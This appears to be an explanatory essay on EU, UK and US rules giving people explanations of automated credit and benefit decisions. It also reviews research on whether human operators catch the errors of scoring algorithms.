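In the later case, a phone company refused an Austrian customer, CK, a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK asked how the check worked, and the dispute went through the Austrian authorities and courts until a court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose.

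In February 2025, the court ruled in case C-203/22 that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation. Even if the system is complex, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result, clearly enough for the person to understand which data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not follow either. The court added that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

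Applied to the loan example, the ruling suggests the following answers.

| The bank's reply to the applicant | Is it adequate? |
|---|---|
| The code and formula of the model | No, because she can't understand them |
| A leaflet that lists what the bank considers for everyone | No, because it doesn't show how the bank used her data |
| "With two open cards instead of four, you would have got the loan" | Possibly, though it leaves out the missed payment |
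| The table of points, with a plain sentence about each entry | Very probably |

The reply about credit cards is true, easy to understand and close to what the court suggested, but it points her away from the error. She could still use the rest of Article 15 to demand a copy of her data, and Article 16 to have the false entry corrected, but only if she realised that she needed to ask.

A company can no longer refuse to explain a decision simply by citing a trade secret, as SCHUFA tried to do. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access when it would endanger a trade secret, but the EU's Court of Justice held that a country may not decide the outcome in advance like this. The procedure is fairer than letting the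 company judge its own claim, but it is slow, and few people will go to court over €10 a month.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions stop applying once a human plays a real part in the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act covers some of the decisions this leaves out. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, such as the bank's, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

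Those elements can include the officer's own reasoning. An applicant might learn that her score was 570 and that the officer had never checked the missed payment. But Article 86 gives her no right to contest the decision or have someone reconsider it. The article doesn't apply where EU law already provides the same right, or to systems that manage critical infrastructure. It also wouldn't help someone whom a bank had turned down for suspected fraud, because the credit entry in Annex III exempts fraud detection.

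It is uncertain whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, gave the amendments final approval in June 2026. The amendments delayed the high-risk rules in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026.

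However, Article 6, which determines when a system counts as high-risk, is in one of the delayed sections. On a stricter reading, no system on the Annex III list is legally high-risk until 2 December 2027, so Article 86 applies to none of them before then. Someone seeking an explanation today could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list, which already exists. The stricter reading seems somewhat stronger, because Article 6 also exempts some listed systems, and nobody can tell which without applying it. The Act's exemption for older systems may also mean that Article 86 won't cover many existing scorecards even after 2027. For now, a refused applicant would be safer relying on the GDPR.

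### The proposed changes to the GDPR

The GDPR may change as well. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed further amendments, including changes to Article 22, in the data part of its Digital Omnibus. At present, a bank that relies on the contract exception must show that an automated decision is necessary, and an applicant can object that a loan officer could have made it. The Commission proposed to remove that objection and to replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement of when such decisions are allowed.

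National governments at first appeared to resist the proposal to weaken Article 22. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, noted in *The Digital Omnibus* that an early compromise draft had dropped the proposal. Its *Data Omnibus Analysis Council Compromise text* (2026) welcomed that draft's deletions but warned that other changes could still affect how the GDPR's safeguards work in practice.

Part of the proposal reappears in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June. Its preamble again describes Article 22 as a right not to be subject to automated decisions, but adds that a company may automate a decision that a contract requires even if a human could make it. A bank could therefore decide on a loan without a loan officer, and the applicant would depend on her rights to obtain human intervention and contest the decision afterwards.

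The governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026. White summarises its changes to the GDPR in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* but does not mention Article 22. The June preamble is therefore only a guide to what the governments want, and the final wording may differ.

The position also affects access requests, which matter more to someone looking for a false entry. Organisations can already refuse a request that is manifestly unfounded or excessive. The Commission wanted to treat it as abuse when people use their right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. A bank might have used that against an applicant who wanted her file to fight a refusal. The June draft would instead require the organisation to demonstrate an abusive intention, for example when someone offers to withdraw a request in return for a benefit. Repeated requests would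 not automatically be excessive. However, an intention to "adversely affect a judicial procedure" would count as abusive, which a company might try to use against someone gathering evidence for a lawsuit.

Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus* that the October position would make refusals easier than they are now, and that the Council's announcement does not specify how much easier. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the German government had wanted the likely effects assessed beforehand.

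None of this is law, and Article 22 and both court rulings stand until Parliament and the Council agree. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can begin only after that. This timetable rules out an agreement by the end of 2026, which the EU's national leaders had asked for. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, described Parliament's camps as still far apart in early October.

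### Britain and Colorado

The United Kingdom has already made a larger change by replacing Article 22 in its version of the GDPR through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement on most legal grounds, although tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Most of the protection therefore comes after the decision, which makes it more important that people understand what happened to them.

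Colorado has moved towards a similar model. SB 26-189, passed in 2026, replaced a broader 2024 AI law that imposed general duties to prevent discrimination. The new law, due to apply from January 2027, focuses on notice, reasons after an adverse decision, correction of wrong data and human review. American lenders already had to give reasons for refusing credit, but Colorado's law also covers decisions in fields such as employment and housing.

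### Whether explanations help or only calm

A right to reasons could calm people without making them better off. The applicant might accept the refusal after a polite letter about her credit cards, and the bank would get fewer complaints. The bank also chooses which of several true explanations to send, and it has little reason to pick the one she is most likely to dispute. Vredenburgh acknowledges that a simplified account of a complex model can also give people an illusion of understanding. Even an honest and complete explanation may achieve nothing, as in the four failed challenges that Stewart found.

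Vredenburgh replies that the right to explanation is one of a set of protections. People refused benefits need an appeals process to overturn the decision, and they need an explanation to tell whether they have grounds to appeal. This seems a good answer for the GDPR, which combines reasons with access to the data and a right to contest the decision. It is less convincing for Article 86, which provides an explanation but no means of acting on it.

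A regulator could find out whether explanations help by measuring how many wrong decisions people get reversed, instead of how satisfied they are. If inspectors rechecked a random sample of 1,000 refusals and found that 50 were wrong, but the people affected had got only five of those reversed, the letters explaining the refusals would not have helped the other 45 people get their decisions corrected, however clear and reassuring the letters were.

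## The case for relying on outside checks instead of either person

Someone other than the loan officer or the applicant should recheck a sample of refusals. Some critics think such outside checks should be the main safeguard. These checks include tests before an organisation starts using a system, audits of its decisions afterwards, and regulators or courts that can force it to change. These critics argue that the most harmful faults affect whole groups, and that nobody can see such a fault by looking at one case, however well they understand it.

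### A sensible reason for every refusal

Suppose a bank refuses loans to anyone with less than three years of credit history in the country. It receives 1,000 applications from people born in the country and 1,000 from people who moved there as adults. In each group, 800 people would repay a loan and 200 would default.

| | Born in the country | Born abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
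| Would repay | 800 | 800 |
| Would repay, but the bank refuses them | 80 | 160 |
| Would default, and the bank refuses them | 120 | 120 |
| **Share of good borrowers refused** | **10%** | **20%** |

The bank gives all 480 rejected applicants the same reason, that their credit history is too short. The reason is true for every applicant, and it is sensible, because half of the people with short histories would default, compared with about one in ten people with longer histories. But the bank refuses good borrowers born abroad twice as often as good borrowers born in the country. Someone born in the country with a short history often has little experience of credit, while someone from abroad may have spent twenty years repaying loans elsewhere.

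A rejected applicant from abroad who checks her file will find it accurate. She may be sure that she would have repaid, but so are many people who go on to default. The loan officer might notice having refused 280 applicants born abroad and 200 other applicants, but that difference doesn't prove a fault, because it could also arise if more of the people born abroad would default. Collecting all 480 refusal letters would reveal nothing, because they are identical.

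To find the fault, someone has to know which group each applicant belongs to and who would have repaid. The bank has no repayment records for people it refused, but it could lend to a random sample of those who fail its rule and wait to see who repays. Among people who fail the rule, about 40 in 100 of those born in the country would repay, compared with about 57 in 100 of those born abroad. A regulator might get similar figures from credit records showing whether rejected applicants repaid other lenders.

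### Green's objection to human oversight

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 documents that prescribe human oversight, including laws, official guidance and court rulings. They take three approaches:

- Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does.
- Fourteen stress that a person must be free to depart from the algorithm's advice.
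- Seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", though none of them defines the word precisely.

Green finds two flaws in these policies. The first is that people can't do what the policies expect of them. A restriction on solely automated decisions changes nothing in courts or child protection, where a person usually makes the final decision already. Elsewhere, an agency can avoid the restriction by having someone rubber-stamp the results, although the SCHUFA ruling has since narrowed this loophole in the EU.

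Letting people override an algorithm also does less good than expected. In several parts of the United States, judges often overrode software recommendations to release defendants before trial. Studies also found that judges tended to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. For meaningful oversight, the policies call for reviewers to understand the algorithm, but Green cites experiments in which explanations failed to help people catch its mistakes.

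Most of this evidence is about people second-guessing a prediction, not checking a fact such as a missed payment. Green also acknowledges a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

The second flaw is that a promise of human oversight makes bad systems look safe. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The court worried about errors and bias but let judges use the scores in sentencing if they exercised their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green considers this reasoning circular. If the score can't change a sentence, judges have no reason to look at it, and if it can, the court's worries about its accuracy still apply.

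Oversight policies also shift blame to the operator. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective should have investigated properly, but Green seems right that the people who chose such a system were more responsible for the arrest. Better detective work would not have resolved the objection that police should not use facial recognition at all, and Green thinks it would have made that objection harder to raise.

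### Institutional oversight

Green's alternative, institutional oversight, requires a government agency to justify a system before using it. In the first stage, the agency writes a report on whether the system is appropriate. Green would ban some uses outright. For the rest, whether a system is appropriate depends on how much individual judgement the decision needs and whether rigorous, open tests have found the algorithm accurate and fair.

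| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm makes most or all of the decisions | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

An agency that wants staff to work with an algorithm must also show that the combination works. Green suggests testing it first with members of the public, which is quick, and then with the staff who would use it. The agency may adopt the algorithm only if these tests suggest that it improves people's decisions and that people can oversee it. The agency must then keep monitoring, for example by checking whether staff override the algorithm more often for one racial group than for another.

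In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report and decides whether the agency may go ahead. Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted a similar procedure for surveillance technology in 2018. City departments describe what they want to use and how they would control it, and the city council discusses the proposal at a public meeting before approving or rejecting it.

Under this scheme, a benefits agency that wanted to score claims for fraud would have to check whether the scores wrongly flagged one group more often than another before it stopped anyone's payments. Green's proposal is for governments, though. No council votes on a bank's scorecard, so a financial regulator would have to approve it.

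The scheme has drawbacks even for governments. Green accepts evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately and fairly than officials do. If an agency's existing decisions are worse than the algorithm's, they continue to harm people while the agency runs its tests. Public approval may also do little to protect a minority. Most voters will never claim a particular benefit, so a council could approve a harsh fraud score for its claimants because the score is popular. Green calls robust public participation an open challenge. The first stage therefore seems more valuable than the second, because evidence about errors is useful whoever makes the final choice.

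### The burden on the person affected

In *Slave to the Algorithm* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale object to relying on the affected person. They warn that a right to an explanation could create a "transparency fallacy", in which a company could point to its explanations as proof that people can protect themselves. They compare it to online consent, where people tick a box without reading the privacy policy and the company can then say that they agreed. Edwards and Veale think most people are "too time-poor, resource-poor, and lacking in the necessary expertise" to protect themselves.

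In the bank example, an applicant from abroad would have to ask why the bank refused her and realise that a true reason might still be unfair. She would then need to find hundreds of other applicants and learn which of them repaid loans elsewhere. If she works two jobs and is still learning the language, she is among the people least able to do this, and she belongs to the group the rule harms. Data protection law gives her rights over her own data, but not over the other applicants' data, which she would need as evidence.

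Edwards and Veale also point out that many people want something other than an explanation. Mario Costeja González went to the EU's highest court to make Google remove a link to an old newspaper page about a debt he had long since repaid. He apparently had no interest in why Google ranked the page so highly.

They do accept that an explanation can help someone overturn a refusal of credit or welfare, which covers the woman whose record wrongly showed a missed payment. They object to treating explanation as a complete remedy, and their argument doesn't count against the narrower right to see one's record and appeal.

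Edwards and Veale would put more of the burden on organisations. The GDPR already requires a deployer to assess the impact of high-risk automated decisions in advance. If the assessment indicates a high risk, the deployer must consult the data protection regulator, which can ban the system. Independent bodies could also certify systems against standards for each sector. But Edwards and Veale admit that regulators often lack money and technical staff, that privacy seals have a poor record, and that assessments may turn into form-filling. A bank could complete such a form without comparing its two groups of applicants.

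### The American rule of April 2026

Until 2026, American credit regulations protected both individuals and groups. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex and national origin. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to send applicants they turn down an adverse action notice giving the reasons. It also recognised an "effects test", under which a lender could be liable if a neutral rule had a disparate impact on a protected group, even if the lender intended no harm.

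A lender could defend the rule by showing it met a legitimate business need, but not if a less harmful rule would meet that need equally well. If the bank in the example were American, it could easily show a need for its three-year rule, which keeps out 240 people who would default. But suppose counting foreign credit history would keep out the same 240 while wrongly refusing 80 good borrowers from abroad instead of 160. Under the effects test, the bank would probably have had to change its rule.

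On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule that removed the test from Regulation B. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the Act does not recognise liability for disparate impact. Since 21 July, Regulation B has covered only deliberate discrimination, including choosing a neutral criterion as an intentional proxy for race or another protected characteristic. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an analysis by a consumer advocacy group, points out that the rule did not change adverse action notices.

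All 480 rejected applicants would therefore still get accurate letters. But a federal rule that gave lenders a legal reason to compare groups is gone. The bank might still compare them for profit, since it is turning away 240 good customers, but it would not be breaking Regulation B if it found the fairer rule and ignored it. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement before the rule changed.

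The bureau's main reason is legal. The Act prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics, and according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026), the bureau concluded that these words do not refer to the effects of an action. The bureau also expects lenders to save money and face less legal risk, but it had no data to quantify these effects, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. The bureau thought some consumers might get lower prices or faster decisions, and accepted that others might face greater barriers to credit. A defender could add that a bank knows its own intentions but can't easily predict which of its sensible rules will affect one group more than another.

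NCLC replies that regulators and courts had read the Act the other way for 50 years, and that Congress amended it several times without objecting. In 1971 the Supreme Court interpreted a similar employment law to cover discriminatory effects, and according to NCLC, Congress modelled the credit law on that approach. Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the change. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed another suit on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

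The courts may decide what Congress meant, but that won't settle whether group checks are worth having, because the bureau's legal argument doesn't depend on whether individual notices expose unfair rules.

Some checks for disparities between groups remain. The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate impact claims over mortgages, and some states allow them for other loans. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* describes a Massachusetts settlement with a student lender over AI models that could harm Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. The loss of these checks is therefore greatest for car loans, credit cards and personal loans in states without such laws. Outsiders will also have less data on small-business loans, because in May 2026 the CFPB dropped prices and reasons for denial from what lenders must report.

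### What an audit leaves undone

If a regulator finds the fault in the three-year rule and orders the bank to count foreign credit history, future applicants will benefit. But the 280 people from abroad whom the bank has already refused get nothing automatically, and an audit that used a sample can't identify the 160 who would have repaid. Delay is worse for someone who depends on a benefit. The man having chemotherapy needs his money for rent this month, so an audit that finds in his favor next year would come too late. A regulator could reduce this problem by making the deployer reopen every refusal under a faulty rule, so that nobody has to appeal.

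Reopening those cases would not help the woman whose record wrongly shows a missed payment. That error has nothing to do with her group, and one false entry among 2,000 files will hardly change an average.

Auditors also need access to the deployer's records and a way to know who belongs to which group. Group membership is difficult to establish in American lending because Regulation B limits what lenders may ask about protected characteristics. Auditors need to choose their own tests, since an organisation that tests its own system can make it look better than it is without falsifying anything.

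Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. Eight reasonable set-ups of the model were all between 68.2% and 70.3% accurate, but their answers differed on 24.3% of the questions. When Yorke left out those questions, the main set-up's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although none of its answers had changed. Yorke also analysed 37 British and EU documents on checking AI in public services, and found that the EU documents let providers make important choices about what to measure and which results are good enough.

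The developer of a fraud score could leave out the difficult claims in the same way, and stopping someone's benefit is much more serious than sorting parliamentary questions. An auditor who received only the final percentage could not tell that claims were missing, so auditors also need access to the individual decisions behind it.

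## Do operators who understand a system catch its mistakes?

Green's case against human oversight rests partly on experiments in which people used algorithms badly. Reviewers did better in some later experiments, and a likely reason is that they were given more than the people in the earlier ones. A bank, for example, can give its loan officer a score, such as 570, and can add an explanation, such as the table of points, as well as the time and authority to disagree. Researchers don't always separate these, so when a score doesn't help, it can look as if explanations and authority wouldn't help either.

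A loan officer who often overrides a system is not necessarily good at catching its mistakes. Suppose a bank's system refuses 100 applicants and 10 of those refusals are wrong. If she overturns all 100, she catches every mistake, but she also lends to 90 people the system was right to refuse. She only helps if she overturns a larger share of the wrong refusals than of the right ones. An explanation that leads her to accept more refusals of both kinds has only made her more trusting of the system.

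### A score with no explanation

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real American defendants and estimated the chance that each would miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. Courts had released all the defendants, so the researchers knew what each one had done. Of the participants, 304 also saw a statistical model's estimate, with no explanation, and the other 250 saw only the profiles.

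The score helped participants, but they would have done better by copying it. With a 50% cut-off, participants without the score wrongly predicted trouble for 17.7% of the defendants who caused none. That error rate was 14.8% for participants with the score and 10.1% for the score alone.

Green and Chen also measured how far the score moved people:

I = (t − c) / (r − c)

Here c is the average estimate from people without the score, t is the average from people with it, and r is the score itself. If people without the score estimate 40%, the score is 60% and people who see it estimate 52%, its influence is 12/20, or 0.6. The actual average was 0.61, so participants gave the score slightly more weight than their own judgement. When the score was higher than people's unaided estimates, it influenced them more for Black defendants (0.68) than for white ones (0.54), even though the model did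 not use race.

Participants' ratings of the score's accuracy were not significantly related to how accurate it had been on the 25 defendants they assessed, and participants who were more confident in their own estimates did worse.

This is fair evidence against asking people to improve on a prediction by instinct, but weak evidence about whether a loan officer with a bank statement would catch a mistake. The participants were not judges, and half of them finished in 12 minutes or less. The profiles gave them the five facts the model used, plus race and gender. They had no documents to check and nobody to call, so they could not have discovered that a prior arrest on the record belonged to someone else.

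*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, by Green and Chen, reports a second experiment that added loan applications and tested several ways of presenting the score, including one that explained it. Almost all of them made people's predictions more accurate. But participants could not judge the score's accuracy under any of them, or rely on the score more when it was more accurate.

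A more accurate prediction may not lead to a better decision. A judge has to weigh the risk of releasing a defendant against the defendant's liberty, and a caseworker has to weigh the risk of fraud against a family's need for rent. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) presents laboratory evidence suggesting that seeing a score can make people care more about risk and less about everything else. A fraud score might therefore make an operator harsher, even if the operator catches none of its mistakes.

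### Social workers who knew what the score left out

In one Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Grimon and Mills ran a trial there from November 2020 to March 2022 that covered 4,681 children (*Better Together?*, 2026). The teams could consult a risk score for about half of the households, chosen at random, and worked as usual for the rest.

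A team first heard the caller's full report read aloud. One member, usually the supervisor, then opened the tool, which showed a score from 1 to 20 for each child and displayed the household's highest score most prominently. A corner of the screen showed the estimated chance that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. It was under 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for a 15 and 48% for a 20. The workers knew what kinds of information the model used, mostly the family's past contact with the agency, but they got no explanation of why a particular score was high or low. They then discussed the case until they all agreed, and they were free to ignore the score.

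Children in the group with the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although a difference that large could still be due to chance (p = 0.068). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also fell, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). This improvement is small, but the teams achieved it by choosing better among children with similar scores, without investigating more families or investigating high-scoring children more often than before. The children they decided not to investigate came to less harm than those that teams without the score had decided not to investigate.

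The most plausible reason is that the workers had the new report, which was not among the model's inputs. A child with no history at the agency could get a low score even when the caller made a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate. A family with a long history could get a high score when the caller described nothing that the law counts as abuse. The workers had practised on examples like these before the trial, so they knew what the score left out. In their notes, they mentioned family structure and changes over time somewhat more often when they had the score. Grimon and Mills suspect that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together the family's past and let them concentrate on the call. They can't rule out that any number on the screen, right or wrong, would have had part of this effect by reminding workers to consider the history.

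The trial is also the best evidence that operators can reduce a system's unfairness, but this evidence is less certain. Teams without the score investigated Black children at a rate about 20 percentage points higher than other children. The rate for Black children was about 13 points lower when teams had the score. The sample included only 170 Black children, so the true figure could be quite different. The clearest change was among Black children with low scores, whom teams often investigated when they didn't have the score. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income shrank by half to four-fifths, but none of these changes was statistically significant.

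The comparison with the algorithm alone is a simulation, because the law did not allow the agency to decide by score alone. Grimon and Mills took the children whose teams had not seen the score, ranked them by it, and asked what would have happened if the agency had investigated the top 30%. It would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers did. The teams with the score did slightly better on children's health than the simulated rule, but the difference could be due to chance.

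Dutch caseworkers also received risk scores without reasons, with much worse results, so the Colorado design is not safe in itself. The Colorado workers had a separate source of information and a meeting in which to use it.

The Allegheny County study that Green acknowledges tested more directly whether operators notice mistakes, because a technical fault made a similar tool display some wrong scores. According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026), Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers followed the score less often when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. The fault was in the model's input data, which makes it the closest real equivalent to the applicant's falsely recorded missed payment. The workers didn't need to understand the model to doubt a score that didn't fit the case.

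These results fit a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen them when the AI was better. Grimon and Mills add that the combination seems to work better when people know which parts of the task they do better than the AI. In the pretrial experiment, participants did worse than the score and had no way of knowing when to trust their own judgment.

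As models improve, fewer operators will be better than the software at predicting who will repay, but operators need that skill less when they are checking facts. A loan officer may be bad at predicting defaults and still be able to call the phone company and confirm that the applicant paid her bill.

### Admissions officers and two rival scores

Experienced reviewers can also resist a score without catching any mistakes. Lee and colleagues worked with a selective American university that gave its admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 estimating each applicant's chance of admission. They trained two models on slightly different past years and applied both to 19,545 applications. The models had similar overall accuracy but gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants. Officers saw only one of the two scores, chosen at random, and did not know which model it came from.

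Showing officers the higher score instead of the lower one raised an applicant's chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the officers had simply deferred to the score, applicants would have gained a lot from a lucky draw. Lee and colleagues can rule out an effect much larger than one percentage point. The draw could still have mattered, since the university admitted only about 4% of the applicants whose scores differed, and one extra point would raise their chance of admission by roughly a quarter.

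The result is evidence against automation bias in this office, but it doesn't show good oversight, as Lee and colleagues say. The officers may have weighed the score sensibly against essays and recommendation letters, or they may have barely looked at it. Nor could anyone say which of the two scores was wrong, because there is no correct answer to who deserves a place. An officer who ignores a score avoids its errors but also gets no benefit from it, so the university would have no reason to pay for it.

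### An explanation that revealed the bad rule

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre went further and showed professionals exactly how a biased system worked. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report that reviewers followed fair and unfair advice equally often. The 1,411 participants worked in hiring or banking in Italy and Germany, and each made twelve choices between two applicants. Some had no AI, some had a "fair" one that ignored gender and nationality, and some had a "generic" one that used both. Those with an AI saw a grade for every characteristic and an overall grade, as in this example from the generic version.

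| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Man (++) | Woman (−−) |
| Nationality | German (+) | Italian (−) |
| Age | 18–34 (+) | 35–54 (=) |
| Education | Middle (=) | Low (=) |
| Income | High (++) | High (++) |
| Interview | Low (−) | Low (−) |
| **Overall** | **+** | **−** |

The explanation makes the flaw in the rule easy to see. The two applicants have the same grades for education, income and interview, and the first row shows that most of the difference between them comes from gender. The researchers had also warned these professionals that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

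It did not stop the discrimination. Professionals who worked without AI somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI, which also led people to discriminate against Italians.

People often disagreed with both systems, so blind obedience can't be the reason. Even when two applicants' overall grades were two steps apart, people chose the better-graded one only about 55% of the time. The advice had a weak effect on each choice, but always in the same direction, so it changed the overall pattern.

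Money may explain some of it. The applicants were members of the public who had earlier added up numbers or decided how much of a loan to pay back, and the professionals earned more if the person they chose had done well. Most of the professionals would have earned more by always following either system, so even one who understood that the generic AI favoured men could have had a reason to go along with it.

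The finding that professionals put their company's interests first came from follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants. These participants also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and wanted to learn how their decisions turned out, which they seldom found out at work. The EU Policy Lab (2025), a Commission team that summarised the study, concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The evidence seems to better support a narrower conclusion, that showing people a bad rule does little if nobody has told them to correct it or how to do so.

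### When an explanation lowers reliance on wrong answers

Explanations have often made people worse at catching a model's mistakes. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which people who got an explanation accepted more of a model's answers, whether or not they were correct. In one well-known example from 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer questions from a law school entrance test with an AI's help. Explanations made participants more likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Similarly, the clinicians in the EDPS's example did worse when wrong advice came with a simple explanation.

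Other experiments found the opposite. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people to solve mazes with the help of an AI that was sometimes wrong. An explanation that traced the route led people to accept fewer wrong answers when the maze was hard, but made little difference when it was easy, because people could solve an easy maze as quickly as they could check the route. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) concludes from a Stanford analysis that explanations reduce misplaced trust mainly when checking them takes less effort than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to check.

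The two groups of studies differ in how easily a reader can check the explanation. A reader can see at a glance whether a traced route runs through a wall. An argument for one answer to a law school question may sound reasonable even when the answer is wrong, and a careful reader has to work through the whole question again to find out. A person in a hurry will take the fluent argument as a sign that the AI is competent.

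The loan officer's table of points falls somewhere between the two. She can check the arithmetic in seconds, but it was never in doubt. The entry "one missed payment" shows her where to look, but not whether the payment was really missed. If the entry included the phone company's name, the date and a link to a form for querying it, she could check it with one call. She would then be much more likely to find the mistake, even though the bank had explained no more about its model.

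No such improvement would expose the bad rule about frequent movers, because the evidence against it is in other people's files. An explanation of a single case can't help an operator check those files quickly.

### Workload, blame and the cases that reach a reviewer

Laboratory participants usually get every case, enough time to look at it and no boss. Operators at work may have none of these.

Even an explanation that can be checked is useless if the operator has no time to check it. An operator with four minutes for a review can't make a ten-minute phone call to check it. In Colorado, nearly all of the benefit came from complicated cases, including the quarter or so that teams discussed for at least 15 minutes. This doesn't prove that longer meetings protect children, because difficult cases take longer to discuss. But a team with only two minutes for each one could hardly have compared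 the new report with the family's history.

Reliance can also grow with experience. Spatola, a social psychologist, reports that people came to depend more on systems that gave them answers, and then missed even obvious errors when the advice was wrong. A short experiment could easily miss this growing reliance. An officer who has seen 500 correct scores in a row has good reason to trust the next one, and she is least prepared for a mistake when it comes. Lee and colleagues report that Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

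The effect of blame is harder to measure because these experiments did not vary the penalty for overriding, but the settings suggest that it matters. Colorado's social workers faced no professional consequences for leaving the score unused, and when a team decides unanimously, no one person is responsible for an override. Allegheny's workers sometimes had to ask a supervisor, which is inconvenient but shares the responsibility. A loan officer who approves an applicant with a score of 570 on her own has none of these protections, and she already has more to fear from a default than from a wrong refusal.

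Many deployers also send only some cases to an operator, usually the ones that the model is unsure about. HIIG, a German institute for research on the internet and society, studied lending and concluded that human judgement matters most in ambiguous cases, which makes this sound sensible. Sargeant and colleagues describe how such a system can work. It measures uncertainty with a quantity called entropy:

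H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

If an applicant's estimated chance of repaying, p, is 50%, H is 1, its highest value. H is 0 if p is 0% or 100%. A bank might send an application to an officer whenever H is at least 0.81, which happens when p is between about 25% and 75%.

Suppose an applicant's true record would give her an 80% chance of repaying, but her file contains a bankruptcy that belongs to someone with the same name. The entry cuts her estimate to 10%, for which H is 0.47. Because H is low, the software refuses her without an officer opening the file. The more damaging a false entry is, the lower H may be. Entropy can show that the recorded facts predict the outcome poorly, but not that they are false.

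Uncertain predictions also tend to be more common for groups with less data. Sargeant and colleagues analyse a design that hides uncertain predictions and leaves the officer to decide unaided. Recent immigrants with thin credit files, for example, might then wait longer and depend more on which officer they get, while other applicants receive a quick, consistent answer. The researchers prefer to show the prediction with a warning that it is uncertain. They argue that this is safer under British discrimination law, but they don't claim to know whether it leads to better decisions.

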